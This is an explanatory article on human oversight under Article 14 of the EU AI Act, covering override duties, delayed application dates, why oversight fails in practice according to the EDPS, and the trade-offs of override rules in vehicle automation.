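Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by EU safety legislation listed in Annex I, or if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as one in education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

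The provider, usually the developer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires the provider to enable those people, where appropriate and proportionate, to:

- decide not to use the system in a particular situation
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

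Suppose an AI system ranks job applicants. A recruiter could disregard the ranking and interview someone near the bottom, reverse a rejection the system had already issued, or stop the ranking. This system can easily stop in a safe state because applications can be processed later, but a moving machine may need to finish part of its task first.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with the purposes listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I.

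Article 14 does not directly apply to cars and aircraft, which are in Section B. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, lists the few articles that do. A driver's right to override automatic steering therefore comes from vehicle rules such as UNECE's. Much of the rule-based automation in the experiments would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

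### Why a chatbot's user cannot cancel a refusal

Article 14 does not give someone who asks a chatbot about painkillers a right to an answer. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk just because it can refuse a request. Even when a company uses a chatbot for a high-risk purpose, the override is for the people the company assigns to oversee it. The Act defines a "deployer" as an organisation or person using an AI system under their own authority, but excludes anyone using it for a purely personal activity.

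Overriding an output is also different from demanding another one. If a chatbot refuses to assess a job applicant, Article 14 lets the recruiter disregard the refusal and assess the applicant personally, but it doesn't oblige the provider to make the chatbot answer.

### When the power to override exists only on paper

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), disputes the assumption that a person with the authority to override a system is able to do so. The EDPS monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper explains why oversight fails in practice but does not interpret the law.

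Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. They also found it hard to judge whether the algorithm was right. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

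The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the decision, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. Polish advisers formally had a way to intervene, but often lacked information or freedom. In Paula and colleagues' false-braking experiment, drivers could override the braking with the accelerator, but didn't know what the car had detected.

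Explanations may not supply the missing information. In one experiment the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Their choices became less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation that was easy to understand. A plausible reason for a wrong answer can make a person less likely to override it.

Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring the provider to help people remain aware of automation bias. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, but doesn't have this specific duty. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias arises where the system is used. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but can't give an overworked adviser more time. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

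Automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the Act, so Article 14 includes a warning against accepting wrong outputs but none against rejecting correct ones. In the experiments with justified swerves, rejecting a correct action was the greater danger.

### Who bears the cost of a wrong override

A required override protects people when a system makes a mistake it can't detect. The pilots who resisted MCAS were right, and if the system had locked them out, they would have had no defence. An override also keeps responsibility with a person who can act. Without one, a driver could be blamed for a swerve that nobody in the car could stop.

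However, this argument supports an override only if people can use it. The EDPS warns organisations against adding a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. If the law requires an override that drivers don't have time to use, it may only shift the blame from the manufacturer to the driver.

Restrictions on overrides can protect people who have no say in them. A driver who cancels a justified swerve may hit a cyclist, and a recruiter may reject an applicant after overriding a fair recommendation. The EDPS cites a study involving 1,400 professionals in which those making hiring and lending decisions did not tend to follow fair recommendations over unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

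But a false activation can hurt bystanders too, so protecting them doesn't always mean restricting the driver. It depends on how often the driver is right when the driver and the system disagree. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated car blocks 100 steering inputs because it predicts they would cause a collision, and it is right about 90 of them. The restriction prevents more harm than it causes unless blocking a correct input does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as allowing a wrong one. A system that is right 99% of the time overall could still fail this test if it is usually wrong when drivers resist it.

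People also have a stronger claim to override a safety intervention when they bear most of the risk themselves. An adult who eats more sugar than their insulin pump's advisory software recommends mainly risks their own health, but someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make explosives may endanger strangers. The law can reasonably protect an override in the first case without creating one in the second.

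### Rules between a free override and none

A rule can allow overrides but require them to be deliberate. Regulation 157 requires a safeguard against switching off automated lane keeping by accident, such as needing a double press, and the driver must be in control of the steering when it is switched off. The extra step does little harm when the car is driving normally, but a similar safeguard can take too long in an emergency swerve. With Hesse and colleagues' 22-degree threshold, every driver overrode the false swerve too late to stay in the lane.

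A system that turns back on at each start limits the effect of one bad experience. A driver who starts the car four times a day would have to switch lane assistance off about 1,460 times a year to keep it off, instead of once. Drivers who find it only slightly annoying will probably leave it on. Others may switch it off by habit before every trip, much as developers approve prompts without reading them. Cox and colleagues' dealership figures don't show how many would do this, because they cover only systems that keep their last setting.

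By contrast, Regulations 171 and 157 require systems that take over continuous driving to stay off until the driver deliberately switches them on. This makes drivers less likely to be surprised to find the car steering itself.

The EU's General Safety Regulation also requires that drivers be able to easily silence the audible warnings from emergency braking and lane keeping without disabling anything else. That could keep more systems in use, since most audible speed warnings were off in the dealership study.
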